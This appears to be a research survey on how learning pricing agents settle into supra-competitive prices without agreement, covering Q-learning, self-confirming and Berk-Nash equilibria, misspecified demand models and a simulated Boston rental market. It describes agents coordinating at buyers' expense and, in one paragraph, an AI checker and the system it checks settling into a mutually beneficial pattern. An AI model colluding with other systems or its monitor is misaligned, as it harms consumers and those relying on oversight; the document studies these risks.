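# How limited learning agents settle into harmful coordination

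## Harmful coordination, limited learners and the games used to study them

Learning agents are programs that choose an action, observe what it earned and adjust their next choice. Firms use them to set prices, bid for advertising and trade securities. Several agents in the same market can settle on behaviour that benefits all of them but costs others money, such as charging prices well above the competitive level. People do this by talking to each other, or by watching each other and retaliating. Programs that can do neither sometimes reach the same result, which is puzzling. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studied pairs of pricing programs that each had a record of only their own prices and profits, and no information that a rival existed. Under some common learning rules, both settled on the high price, although either would have earned more by undercutting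 the other. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai) had already found that independent programs that ignore competitors' prices can end up at the price a monopolist would choose.

Harmful coordination is a settled pattern of joint behaviour that benefits the agents at the expense of somebody outside the group. This definition leaves out motive because simple programs may not have one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, notes that it is hard to ascribe any intent to collude to trading algorithms. Many economists prefer the narrower term "collusion", which requires a scheme that rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) presents both this view and the reply that high prices hurt consumers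 whatever mechanism produced them. Both sides have a point, since the harm is the reason to care and the choice of remedy depends on the mechanism.

### A game with two prices

The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two sellers each choose a high price H or a low price L, at the same time, and earn the following amounts per round.

| One seller's payoff | Rival charges H | Rival charges L |
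|---|---|---|
| Charges H | 0.7 | 0 |
| Charges L | 1 | 0.3 |

If the rival charges H, a seller earns 1 by charging L and 0.7 by charging H. If the rival charges L, the seller earns 0.3 by charging L and nothing by charging H. L therefore dominates H, meaning that it is more profitable whatever the rival does. Both sellers charging L is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Yet each would earn more than twice as much if both charged H. Two sellers who each consider only their own profit in a single round should end up earning 0.3 each, and the question is what could keep them at 0.7.

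### Agreement, strategy and the limited learner

The plainest case of harmful coordination is an agreement between competitors. The US Federal Trade Commission treats an agreement on prices as price fixing whether competitors wrote it down, spoke it or revealed it only by their conduct. It also warns that equal prices alone do little to prove an agreement. Wheat often sells at one price because one farmer's wheat is much like another's, and petrol stations may all raise prices on the same morning because crude oil went up.

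Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement if each expects a price cut to bring retaliation. Lawyers call this tacit collusion, and the US Supreme Court, in a passage that *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) quotes, described it as "not in itself unlawful". In the two-price game, suppose each seller charges H until the other charges L, and then charges L for ever. Suppose also that a payoff one round later counts for 0.95 of a payoff now (the discount factor). Staying at H is then worth 0.7 / (1 − 0.95) = 14. Undercutting earns 1 at once and 0.3 in every later round, for a total of 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 / 0.05 = 6.7. Neither seller gains by deviating, and the same holds for any discount factor above about 0.43. Charging H is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, although it is not part of one in a single round. This is strategic coordination, and the threat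 behind it is a reward-punishment scheme. Each seller needs some memory of what the rival did and enough concern for the future.

The programs in the opening puzzle had no record of the rival's prices, so they could not punish a cut, and their high prices came from their limits as learners. A limited learner is an agent whose model, memory, exploration or update rule keeps it from finding its best reply to the others. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call the resulting high prices "spurious" because the programs are missing a chance to earn more, not avoiding a cut that would bring retaliation. Researchers have not always distinguished such limits from strategy. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, observe that the phrase "algorithmic collusion" covers sellers who estimate demand as if they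 had no rival, programs that learn to punish price cuts, and programs without memory that end up coordinating. Only the programs that punish are acting strategically, while the other two cases result from a false model of demand and a lack of memory.

### How a learner can miss the better price

A program that starts with no knowledge of the market has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their value. Too little exploration leaves it with outdated estimates for prices it has rarely tried, while too much wastes money on testing prices whose value it already knows. A common compromise is the ε-greedy rule, under which the program picks a price at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the price that looks best. Designers often reduce ε towards zero as learning goes on.

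Many of the simulations use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running value estimate for each action, or for each pair of situation and action. After every round the program corrects one entry of this table:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one round can move the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. Take a learner without memory in the two-price game, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, whose table holds 10 for H and 8 for L. The learner and its rival both charge H, and the learner earns 0.7. The bracket equals 0.7 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.2, so the value of H moves a tenth of the way from 10 to 10.2, which makes it 10.02. The value of L stays at 8 because the learner did not charge L.

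If both sellers go on charging H, the value of H rises gradually towards 14. Against a rival that stays at H, charging L in every round would be worth 20, but the learner's table still lists L at 8. One experiment with L earns 1 and raises this entry only to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 × 14) = 8.63. The learner needs 29 such experiments, all against a rival that still charges H, before L overtakes H. If exploration fades out sooner, the learner stays at the high price permanently, without any threat of punishment.

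Larger tables make the problem worse. In the main experiment of *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), a program chooses among 15 prices and remembers both sellers' last prices. Its table therefore has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and each round still corrects only one.

### Removing the limit

Agreement, strategy and a learner's limit can all produce the same price, so the price alone is not enough to identify the cause. A more useful test is to remove the limit, by giving the learner a better model or more experiments, while leaving the market unchanged. If the price falls to the competitive level, the limit was keeping it high, and if the price does not change, it has another cause.

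Douglas and colleagues prove that, in the two-price game, two identical learners whose rule contains no randomness always come to rate H above L, while two learners that keep a constant rate of random exploration, however small, never do so in the long run. The average payoffs explain the difference. When two learners choose at random and independently of each other, H earns 0.35 on average and L earns 0.65, so they learn to prefer L, the better reply. When they always make the same move, H earns 0.7 and L earns 0.3, so the same averaging leads them to prefer H.

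Calvano and colleagues made a similar comparison in their 2023 note, using Q-learners in a market where the unit cost is 1 and buyers pay at most 2. The learners had no memory, so punishment was impossible. One group began with value estimates that were all far too high. Such a learner tries a price, earns less than it estimated, and moves on to the next, and it stops experimenting once its estimates have fallen to what it actually earns. This group settled on prices well above cost. A second group explored at random instead, and its prices almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest price on the grid that still covered the cost. This is good evidence that the first group's high prices were caused by a poor way of experimenting.

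Then the same researchers gave the randomly exploring learners a memory of one round. Those that put enough weight on the future now earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. Memory is therefore an awkward limit to remove, because a longer memory lets a learner see more but also lets it retaliate, so a high price can remain for a new reason. The test works best when researchers remove one limit at a time and then check what sustains any high price that remains.

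High prices can also persist without threats. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove that two sellers can use pricing strategies that do not explicitly encode threats, yet bring prices close to the monopoly level and leave neither seller able to gain by switching. So if coordination continues after a limit is removed, we can conclude that it did not need that limit, but not what it did need.

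### The standard two-seller market

Two prices are enough to explain the argument, but most of the simulations use a richer market that Calvano and colleagues made standard with their 2020 experiment, in which Q-learners reached high prices and seemed to defend them by punishment. Two sellers each offer one product, with quality 2 and unit cost 1. Every buyer takes one of the two products or nothing, and the share who buy from seller A follows a logit formula:

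share of A = exp((2 − price of A) / 0.25) / [exp((2 − price of A) / 0.25) + exp((2 − price of B) / 0.25) + 1]

The number 0.25 measures differentiation, or how different the two products seem to buyers. The smaller it is, the more buyers switch over a small price gap. A seller's profit is its price minus 1, times its share.

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price of one round. It satisfies price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − share), which gives about 1.47 when each seller's share is 0.471. The monopoly price maximizes the sellers' joint profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) derives it from price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − 2 × share), which gives about 1.925 when each seller's share is 0.365. The formulas differ because a single seller loses customers who switch to its rival as well as those who buy nothing, while a joint owner of both firms loses only those who buy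 nothing. Any price above the competitive price is supra-competitive, whatever its cause.

Each seller earns 0.337 a round when both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 when both charge the competitive price. If one charges the competitive price while the other charges the monopoly price, the first earns 0.368 and the other 0.118. If sellers can choose only between these two prices, the market is a prisoner's dilemma. Undercutting is even more profitable when all prices are allowed, since the best reply to the monopoly price of 1.925 is about 1.66, which earns 0.41.

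No single price is always best here, because the best reply depends on what the rival charges. But one can eliminate every price for which another price earns more whatever the rival charges, then repeat this with the prices that remain. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that on a fine grid this leaves only prices close to the competitive one. So even this fairly weak standard of self-interest rules out the monopoly price, as long as each seller considers only the current round.

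Researchers use a collusion index to measure where an outcome lies between competition, scored 0, and monopoly, scored 1. The price version is (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price), and the profit version replaces each price with the corresponding profit. Two sellers who both charge 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, score 0.5 by price and 0.71 by profit, because profit flattens out near the monopoly price. Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls. At 2.50 the price index is 2.3 and the profit index is −0.55, since so many buyers have left. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports both versions because a negative profit index can mean prices that are too low or far too high.

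Results that nearly agree can look different when one study scores by profit and another by price. Calvano and colleagues report an average of about 0.85, measured by profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and report 0.67, measured by price. Two sellers charging the price that scores 0.67 would score about 0.86 by profit.

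### Why the same cooperation helps friends and harms buyers

The payoff table doesn't show whether H is good. If H stood for two neighbours each clearing half of a shared drain, everyone would want them to reach 0.7, and a learning rule that got them there would be a success. When the players are sellers, other people pay for their gain. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which argues for building AI systems that cooperate better, acknowledges that cooperation can harm people it leaves out and can undermine competition that serves the public.

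In the two-seller market, raising the price from the competitive to the monopoly level increases the share of potential buyers who buy nothing from about 6% to 27%, and the rest pay 0.45 more. By the usual measure of consumer surplus for logit demand, buyers lose 0.39 per potential buyer, while the two sellers together gain only 0.23.

Coordination can also harm people other than shoppers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on AI systems not cooperating with each other, for example when one system checks another's work. If the checker and the system it checks settle into a pattern that benefits them both, the person who relies on the check is harmed.

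## Self-confirming equilibrium: false beliefs that play never tests

Well before programs set prices, game theorists described how false beliefs can persist because nobody tests them. Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993, defined an equilibrium in which each player does best given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything the player observes but may be false about actions that nobody takes. Fudenberg and Levine called it a "self-confirming equilibrium". Such an equilibrium can keep prices high without any agreement or threat of retaliation, because sellers who wrongly believe that a lower price would earn them less never try it.

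### Beliefs that are right only where play goes

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, state the definition for a game in the form of a tree, where each node is a point at which some player has to move. A player's belief is a probability distribution over the strategies that the others may be using. A set of strategies is a self-confirming equilibrium if every player has a belief such that

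In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player has a belief about how the others will play. Each strategy the player uses is a best response to that belief, and the belief is correct at every node that play reaches with positive probability.

Nash equilibrium keeps condition (a) but requires the belief to be correct at every node, including those that play never reaches.

In one of their examples, a central bank chooses high or low inflation, and the public then chooses high or low unemployment. The bank's payoff is 2 if unemployment is low, plus 1 if inflation is low. The public chooses low unemployment whatever the bank does, so low inflation would give the bank 3. But suppose the bank believes that low inflation causes high unemployment. It expects only 1 from low inflation, so it chooses high inflation and gets 2. Unemployment is low, as the bank predicted, and the bank never sees what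 would have happened under low inflation. These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because the bank would gain by switching to low inflation.

The same outcome would be a Nash outcome if the public really responded to low inflation with high unemployment. Fudenberg and Levine cite a more general result by Battigalli for two-player games in which the players know the odds of any chance events. If each player holds a single belief, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. So for two sellers, a false belief about retaliation and a real threat of it can produce identical prices. To tell them apart, someone has to make a seller deviate, as researchers do when they audit frozen pricing programs.

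With three players, false beliefs can support outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. The example here adds a market setting and payoffs to such a game, discussed in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999). Two sellers earn 1 each while both keep their prices high. Seller 1 can cut its price, and if it does not, seller 2 can. After a cut, a large retailer sees that one of them has cut its price, but not which, and gives its whole order to one seller, which earns 3 while the other earns nothing. Seller 1 keeps its price high because it believes the order would go to seller 2, and seller 2 does the same because it believes the order would go to seller 1. At least one of them is wrong, but while prices stay high, neither sees any evidence against its belief. If the order would go to seller 1 with probability p, a price cut would earn seller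 1 an expected 3p and seller 2 an expected 3(1 − p). At least one of these is 1.5 or more, which is better than the 1 each seller earns by keeping its price high.

The truce can end if both sellers know the retailer's payoffs. If the retailer prefers one seller regardless of who cut first, both sellers make the same forecast and the favoured seller cuts its price.

### What keeps a false belief alive

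A false belief lasts only if the player doesn't see the evidence against it. When a game has one round of simultaneous moves and everyone observes the outcome, Fudenberg and Kamada expect play to reach a Nash equilibrium if it converges. In the two-price game, a seller that knows the payoff table cannot get stuck at H, because L dominates H.

A seller that knows only its own past profits may never discover that a belief about its rival is false. Suppose each seller believes that its rival always ends up matching its price. It then expects 0.7 from H and 0.3 from L, so it charges H, earns the 0.7 it expected, and never learns that L would have earned 1. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use a slightly broader definition of self-confirming equilibrium that allows beliefs about the consequences of one's own actions, not only about others' strategies. By that definition, both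 sellers charging H is a self-confirming equilibrium.

Enough experimentation removes such beliefs. According to results that Fudenberg and Levine review, players who keep trying alternatives forever, at every point that play reaches, learn how the others respond one step off the usual path. Play can then settle only on Nash outcomes. Players may experiment because they follow a fixed rule or because they are patient and so care more about what they could learn. But even very patient players have little reason to test what lies two or more steps off the path, because they so rarely get there. A seller could learn how its rival answers a price cut and still be wrong about what would follow a second cut. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to a theorem in the 1993 paper about when self-confirming outcomes must be Nash, and repaired the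 theorem with a stricter condition.

Fudenberg and Levine themselves doubt that false beliefs explain why firms leave prices unchanged. Firms get a lot of feedback from small price changes, and a firm whose profit rises after one should move step by step to at least a local maximum. The objection is serious for pricing programs, which can change prices easily. But it assumes that small changes are informative, and a seller can learn the effect of its own small price cut only if the rival's price does not move at the same time.

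People in laboratory experiments seem to lose a lot of money through untested beliefs. In ultimatum bargaining, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. Fudenberg and Levine report that responders lost money by knowingly rejecting offers, but proposers lost three to five times as much by not knowing how other offers would have fared. Subjects typically play only about ten rounds, so they have little time to find out.

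### Settling on the least wrong model

In the cases so far, the truth was among the possibilities that a player could consider. A misspecified model excludes it. Esponda and Pouzo extend the idea to such players by requiring their beliefs to fit the data as well as their models allow. They measure the misfit of a parameter θ by a weighted Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in the simplest case is

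K(θ) = sum over actions x of [how often the agent takes x] × E[ln(true probability of the consequence / probability under θ)]

The expectation E uses the true probabilities. K is zero if the model fits perfectly at every action the agent takes, and actions it never takes have no weight. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its belief, and the belief puts all its probability on parameters that minimize K. The definition uses K because Bayesian updating gradually drives the probability of any worse-fitting parameter to zero.

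Their example is a monopolist with no costs that can charge 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so its average revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist thinks demand is a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, 42 and 4, lie outside these ranges.

If the monopolist always charged 2, its best-fitting line would have a = 40 and b = 3. This line predicts revenue of 100 at the high price, so the monopolist would switch to that price. If it always charged 10, every line that fits would make the low price look better, and it would switch back. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which it charges 2 in 35 rounds out of 36 and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, so it expects revenue of 66.7 at either price. More data does not correct this belief. The monopolist keeps selling about 2 units at the high price while its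 model predicts 6.7, because any line in its set that fits better there fits worse at the price it usually charges.

Esponda and Pouzo prove how Berk-Nash equilibrium relates to Nash and self-confirming equilibrium. A game is correctly specified if, for each player, some parameter gives the true distribution of consequences for every action. It is strongly identified if all the best-fitting parameters make the same predictions, even about actions the player does not take. When both conditions hold, Berk-Nash equilibrium is the same as Nash equilibrium. Correct specification alone is enough to make every Berk-Nash equilibrium self-confirming. When the game is misspecified, a Berk-Nash equilibrium may be neither Nash nor self-confirming, because players can be wrong even about what they observe.

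A model that looks wrong can also be harmless. If a seller leaves its rival's price out of its demand curve and that price never changes, the intercept absorbs the price's effect and the seller still predicts demand correctly.

### Two sellers and two self-confirming prices

Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, apply these ideas to a market where false beliefs can support the monopoly price. Each of two sellers, with no costs, sells 1 − (own price) + 0.7 × (rival's price). The competitive price is 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and the monopoly price is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The sellers care only about the current round, so they have no use for punishment. Each predicts its rival's price with a straight line:

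rival's price = c + s × own price

The best price given this belief is (1 + 0.7c) / (2 × (1 − 0.7s)). A seller that believes c = 0.77 and s = 0 thinks its rival does not react, and it charges 0.77. A seller that believes c = 0 and s = 1 thinks its rival always matches its price, and it charges 1.67. If both sellers hold the first belief, or both hold the second, each sees the price it predicted. Every price between 0.77 and 1.67 is also self-confirming for some slope s between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5, for example, both charge 1.05.

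The matching belief keeps each seller from making a profitable price cut. At the monopoly price, each seller earns 0.83. It believes that cutting its price to 1.08 would lower its earnings to 0.73 because the rival would match the cut, but the cut would actually raise them to 1.17. The two sellers set their prices simultaneously, so neither can react within the round. A seller that took account of this timing would see the mistake.

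To select between the two beliefs, Cho and Williams have each seller add a small random shock to its price in every round and re-estimate c and s by least squares. Because the shocks are independent, they produce no lasting evidence of a positive slope. If the sellers weight all rounds equally, their estimates converge with probability one to s = 0 and the price converges to the competitive price, not the monopoly price.

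Prices can nevertheless keep rising to near 1.67. In simulations where recent rounds count for more, the two sellers' shocks occasionally move together for a while by chance. Both sellers then estimate a higher slope, conclude that a price rise would lose them fewer customers, and raise their prices. These joint increases strengthen the link in the data, and within a few rounds both prices are close to 1.67. The rise stops there. The independent shocks then gradually weaken the link, and the sellers undercut each other until prices are back near 0.77. This looks like a cartel followed by a price war, although neither seller can carry out such a plan.

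Sellers that treat the rival's price as a constant, with s fixed at 0, do not have these episodes and earn 0.59 a round on average. Sellers that estimate the slope average 0.68, a little over a third of the way from the competitive to the monopoly profit. When Cho and Williams let each seller weight the two models by their past profits, almost all the weight went to the model with the slope. That model includes the other as a special case, so in this market the more general model led to higher prices. Slower updating makes the episodes much rarer, but smaller price experiments make them easier to trigger.

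### Correct models that still fail to learn

False beliefs can survive even when the model is right and the updating is perfect. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a Bayesian agent that knows that outcomes follow α + β × action + noise and has to learn α and β. The precision of its slope estimate grows according to

new precision = old precision + κ × (action − average past action)²

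where κ is slightly below 1. An action equal to the past average therefore teaches the agent nothing about the slope. As its beliefs settle, its actions settle too, and the information dries up before the agent has learned the truth.

They prove that this happens very generally. If the action depends smoothly on beliefs, and responds to changes in the estimated slope even when predicted sales at the current action stay the same, then complete learning has probability zero at almost every such parameter.

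Suppose a monopolist has no costs and faces true demand of 1 − price, so its best price is 0.5. If it believes demand is 0.667 − 0.5 × price, it charges 0.667, expects to sell 0.333 units and does so on average. If it believes demand is 1.333 − 2 × price, it charges 0.333, and its average sales again match its prediction. Such errors can make a price too high or too low, so the theorem explains why mistakes last but not why sellers would end up overcharging.

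Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto showed in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) that patience does not solve the problem. When a learner is confident in its belief, a small experiment sacrifices little payoff but also teaches little, and for any discount factor below 1 further experiments eventually stop being worthwhile. This is compatible with the older result that patient players learn enough to reach Nash outcomes, because that result concerns the limit as patience grows. A program that had to randomize its price at a constant rate would learn the slope, because the precision of its estimate would grow without bound, but it would give up some profit. A more rational learner would therefore still face this limit unless somebody made it experiment more than it would choose to.

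This theory covers a single agent in a stable environment, and Kaji and colleagues point out that competitors' actions or outside data could supply the missing variation. In Cho and Williams's market, however, a competitor's actions can also mislead. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) analyses players who fear that all their models are wrong. More informative feedback shrinks the set of self-confirming outcomes for these players, but greater caution does not consistently do so, so better feedback looks like the more dependable remedy.

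### Which outcomes learners reach

We can use these concepts to identify which outcomes can last, but not to predict which ones learners will reach. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, in games with slightly randomized payoffs, behaviour can settle down only at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove that it will settle down. To show that learners can reach a particular equilibrium, they have to choose suitable starting beliefs, let the players make mistakes that fade over time, and assume that the best-fitting models predict the same results for the actions the players take.

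The concepts also assume that players do not try to influence their rivals' later play, which excludes reward-punishment schemes. And they often allow many outcomes, like the whole range of prices in Cho and Williams's market. Which of these prices buyers pay depends on what the sellers' models leave out, how the sellers experiment and how they update.

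## Sellers that leave their rivals out of the demand model

Many pricing models leave out competitors' prices, often because a seller cannot track them all. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, give the example of an Amazon seller who competes with other Amazon sellers, other websites and local shops.

A seller that leaves its rivals out of its demand model can still learn from its own records with an estimate-then-optimize rule. It fits a straight line to its past prices and sales, finds the price that would maximize revenue if the line were right, and charges that price in the next round. Then it adds the result to its records and fits the line again. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) argue in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that this is closer to what firms do than Q-learning, which takes long and costly training.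 The rule contains no threats or plan to coordinate, but it can lead sellers to prices as high as the monopoly price.

### How the missing price biases the estimate

Suppose two sellers have no costs and each one's true sales are

sales = a − b × own price + c × rival's price

where b is larger than c, so buyers respond more to a seller's own price than to its rival's. If the rival's price varies independently of the seller's own, the fitted line still has the correct slope of −b, and the rival's average price only raises the intercept.

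The seller misjudges how its price affects sales when the two prices move together. Suppose the rival's price rose by r, on average, for each unit increase in the seller's own price. Sales then changed by −b + c × r for each of those units, and the seller attributes the whole change to its own price. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When r is positive, buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, so the seller charges more.

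Prices come to rest when neither seller expects to gain by changing its price. If both charge p, each sells a − bp + cp. A seller expects a small price rise to gain it that amount per unit of increase, and to cost it (b − cr) × p in lost sales. Setting the two equal gives

p = a / (2b − c − cr)

This is the competitive price when r = 0 and the monopoly price when r = 1. The table uses a = 2.5, b = 1 and c = 0.4, the values from a simulation in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026).

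| r | Estimated slope | Resting price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.79 | 2.55 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.08 | 2.60 |

At r = 0.5 the collusion index is 0.43 by price and 0.67 by profit.

As in Cho and Williams's market, sellers at the monopoly price miss a profitable price cut. A seller that charged 1.67 while its rival stayed at 2.08 would earn 2.78, but the fitted line predicts only 2.50. The line predicts sales correctly at the price the seller charges, which makes this outcome a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

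Baek and colleagues prove that the resting price is also the price sellers would choose if each counted a fraction r of its rival's profit as its own. These sellers don't do this, and may not even know they have a rival. The formula also reproduces Cho and Williams's prices, but here the estimate of how the rival's price moves is implicit in the demand curve.

### Which prices can last

Economists have studied sellers like these at least since Alan Kirman's work on duopolists in *Learning by Firms about Demand Conditions* (1975). Researchers in revenue management later conjectured that a model without rivals might still account for competition, because its data come from a market with competitors. In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) found that, for two sellers, this conjecture holds only sometimes.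 Depending on what the sellers knew and how they estimated demand, prices could converge to the competitive level, the level that maximizes joint profit, or many other levels that depended on where the sellers began. Sellers could also earn more with the wrong model than at the Nash equilibrium.

Cooper and colleagues showed that a range of prices can last when sellers have to learn both the intercept and the slope of demand. According to Baek and colleagues, the method works backwards from a target price, constructing a three-round history after which the sellers stay at that price.

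Prices in the market above can freeze. Suppose demand has no random changes, and seller A has charged 1.89, 1.79 and 1.69 while seller B has charged 1.89, 1.69 and 1.79. Each seller's average price is 1.79, and r is 0.5 for both. Each therefore estimates a slope of −0.8 and calculates that its best price is 1.79. When both charge that price, their sales fall exactly on their fitted lines, so their estimates stay the same and the price never changes again.

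According to a similar result by Baek and colleagues, this market can freeze at any price from 1.25 to 2.08, given the right history. Prices below the competitive level of 1.56 require a history in which the sellers' prices moved in opposite directions. But somebody has to choose each history to produce a particular price, so we can't infer from the result where sellers with ordinary histories will end up.

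### How independent experiments turn into joint price rises

Baek and colleagues study that question for any number of identical sellers. Each seller first charges random prices around some average, independently of the others. These early rounds represent the records a firm already has when it starts using the rule, such as those from years when its staff set prices by hand. Each seller then stops experimenting and follows the estimate-then-optimize rule, fitting its line to its entire history each round. As both phases grow longer, the random process approaches a predictable path, which Baek and colleagues describe with differential equations for the sellers' average prices and for how much their prices have varied together.

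Independent early prices do not guarantee r = 0 or competition. Suppose both sellers in the market above spend 100 rounds charging random prices around 1.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ignoring chance correlations, each at first estimates the correct slope of −1. Its best price against a rival that charges 1.20 on average is (2.5 + 0.4 × 1.20) / 2 = 1.49. Both sellers therefore raise their prices to 1.49 in the same round.

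This joint jump is large compared with the early experiments, so when the sellers refit their lines, r rises from 0 to 0.25 and the estimated slope goes from −1 to −0.9. The next price is 1.59, already above the competitive level. The sellers have again moved away from the old average together, so r rises further. The third price is 1.70 and the tenth is 2.02, close to the monopoly price of 2.08.

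Baek and colleagues prove that this link between prices does not fade. It strengthens whenever two sellers both charge more than their own past averages, or both charge less. Once all the sellers are charging more than their averages, none can be the first to drop below. If a seller's price came down to its average, that round would leave its estimated slope unchanged. But its rivals' average prices would still be rising, which would raise its estimated intercept and push its price back up. The same argument works in reverse for sellers that begin by cutting their prices.

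### Where the prices end up

Baek and colleagues calculate the final price for sellers that all start from the same average price, in the limit of very small early experiments and very many rounds of optimizing. Sellers that start between the competitive and the monopoly price end at their starting price. Sellers that start below the competitive price or above the monopoly price end at the monopoly price, or at the highest allowed price if that is lower. In the market above, an early average of 1.80 leads to a final price of 1.80, but an early average of 1.20 leads to 2.08.

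The reason is that r measures how much of the past variation in prices was joint:

r = joint variation / (joint variation + independent variation)

Sellers that start at 1.20 have to raise their prices a long way together. This joint increase is much larger than their small independent experiments, so r approaches 1. Sellers that start at 1.80 first cut their prices together. When their early experiments were tiny, even a brief joint cut links their prices enough to bring them back to about 1.80.

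Larger early price experiments weaken the effect. If the standard deviation in the example had been 0.20, the first joint jump would have raised r only to 0.02, and the next price would have been 1.50 instead of 1.59. Baek and colleagues also found in their numerical results that noisier early prices led to final prices closer to the competitive level.

Sellers that start from different prices also end above the competitive price if they all begin by moving in the same direction. The exact condition is that every seller's early average price is above its best reply to the others' average, or that every seller's is below. Baek and colleagues call these two regions "best-response cones". From the upper region, prices are above the competitive level as soon as the sellers start optimizing and stay there, while from the lower region they first have to rise.

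In the market above, early average prices of 1.70 and 1.90 meet the condition because the sellers' best replies are 1.63 and 1.59, so both cut their prices. Averages of 1.50 and 2.10 do not meet it because the cheaper seller raises its price to 1.67 while the more expensive one cuts to 1.55.

For two sellers, the cones cover at least a quarter of the possible starting pairs. Baek and colleagues also prove that the sellers always end up inside a cone or on its edge, wherever they start. If they then experiment again around the prices they reached, they will usually meet the condition.

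With many sellers, the chance that all of them meet the condition depends on how similar their early prices are. If each seller's average early price could fall anywhere in the allowed range, that chance would shrink exponentially with the number of sellers. Baek and colleagues consider clustered early prices more realistic, since firms tend to experiment near the going market price. They model this by having two sellers draw their averages from a wide band and the rest draw theirs from between those two. The chance is then at least 25% and rises with the number of sellers. When c is half of b, it is at least 37.5% for two sellers and 42% for ten.

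Prices can also end up too high when the condition fails. Baek and colleagues calculated the outcomes for ten sellers with clustered early prices, in a market where the competitive price was 0.667 and the monopoly price was 1. The average final price was above the competitive level for 79% of the pairs of outer prices they tried. Across all pairs, the average was 0.758, a little over a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The lowest average for any pair was 0.652, only slightly below the competitive level.

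When starting prices are near the boundary between those that lead to competitive pricing and those that lead to near-monopoly pricing, chance decides the outcome. In 2,500 simulations of two sellers whose starting prices averaged 0.66, just under the competitive price, prices stayed near the competitive level in about a quarter of the runs and moved close to the monopoly price in the rest.

### A simulation with Boston rents

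These proofs assume identical sellers and straight-line demand. To test the rule in a more realistic market, Baek and colleagues simulated rented housing in the centre of Boston. They combined census data on rents and households with Calder-Wang and Kim's (2024) estimate of tenants' preferences. The market had 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households with different incomes and tastes. Each rental was a separate firm that fitted a logit demand curve to its own past rents and ignored all the other rentals.

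The researchers chose each rental's cost so that the rents in the data would be the competitive ones. For the middle half of the rentals, the rents that maximized the landlords' joint profit would have been about 24% to 26% higher than these. The simulated landlords experimented for 50 rounds and then optimized for 450. Across the simulations, average early rents ranged from 20% below the competitive level to 30% above it.

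Final rents followed the pattern the theory predicted. They were closest to the competitive level when early rents had been close to it, and they rose towards the monopoly level when early rents had been clustered below or above the competitive level. The median rental ended above its competitive rent over most of the range. The results matched the prediction closely when early rents were similar relative to the competitive level, and less closely when they were more spread out.

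The effect also appeared quickly. In a separate set of runs, early rents averaged 20% below or 20% above the competitive level. Rents were already too high after five rounds of optimizing, and most of the increase came within the first 50.

This simulation is good evidence that the mechanism does not need identical products or linear demand. It does not show that rents in Boston are too high, because it assumes the actual rents are competitive. It also gives each rental its own owner and starts all of them from early rents that are, on average, too low or too high. This shared error makes the landlords' first moves go in the same direction.

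### What changes when sellers keep experimenting

Light and Wang reach a different conclusion about similar sellers. Their model divides time into batches. During each batch, a seller makes small random changes around a central price. It then fits a line to the data from that batch alone and moves its central price part of the way towards the price that looks best. The batches get longer as the random changes get smaller, so the estimates keep improving.

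Light and Wang prove that prices converge to the competitive level if the sellers' experiments are independent. The proof also requires buyers to be sensitive enough to each seller's own price, compared with its rivals' prices, and demand to be close enough to a straight line. The average squared error in the price is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it to about a tenth.

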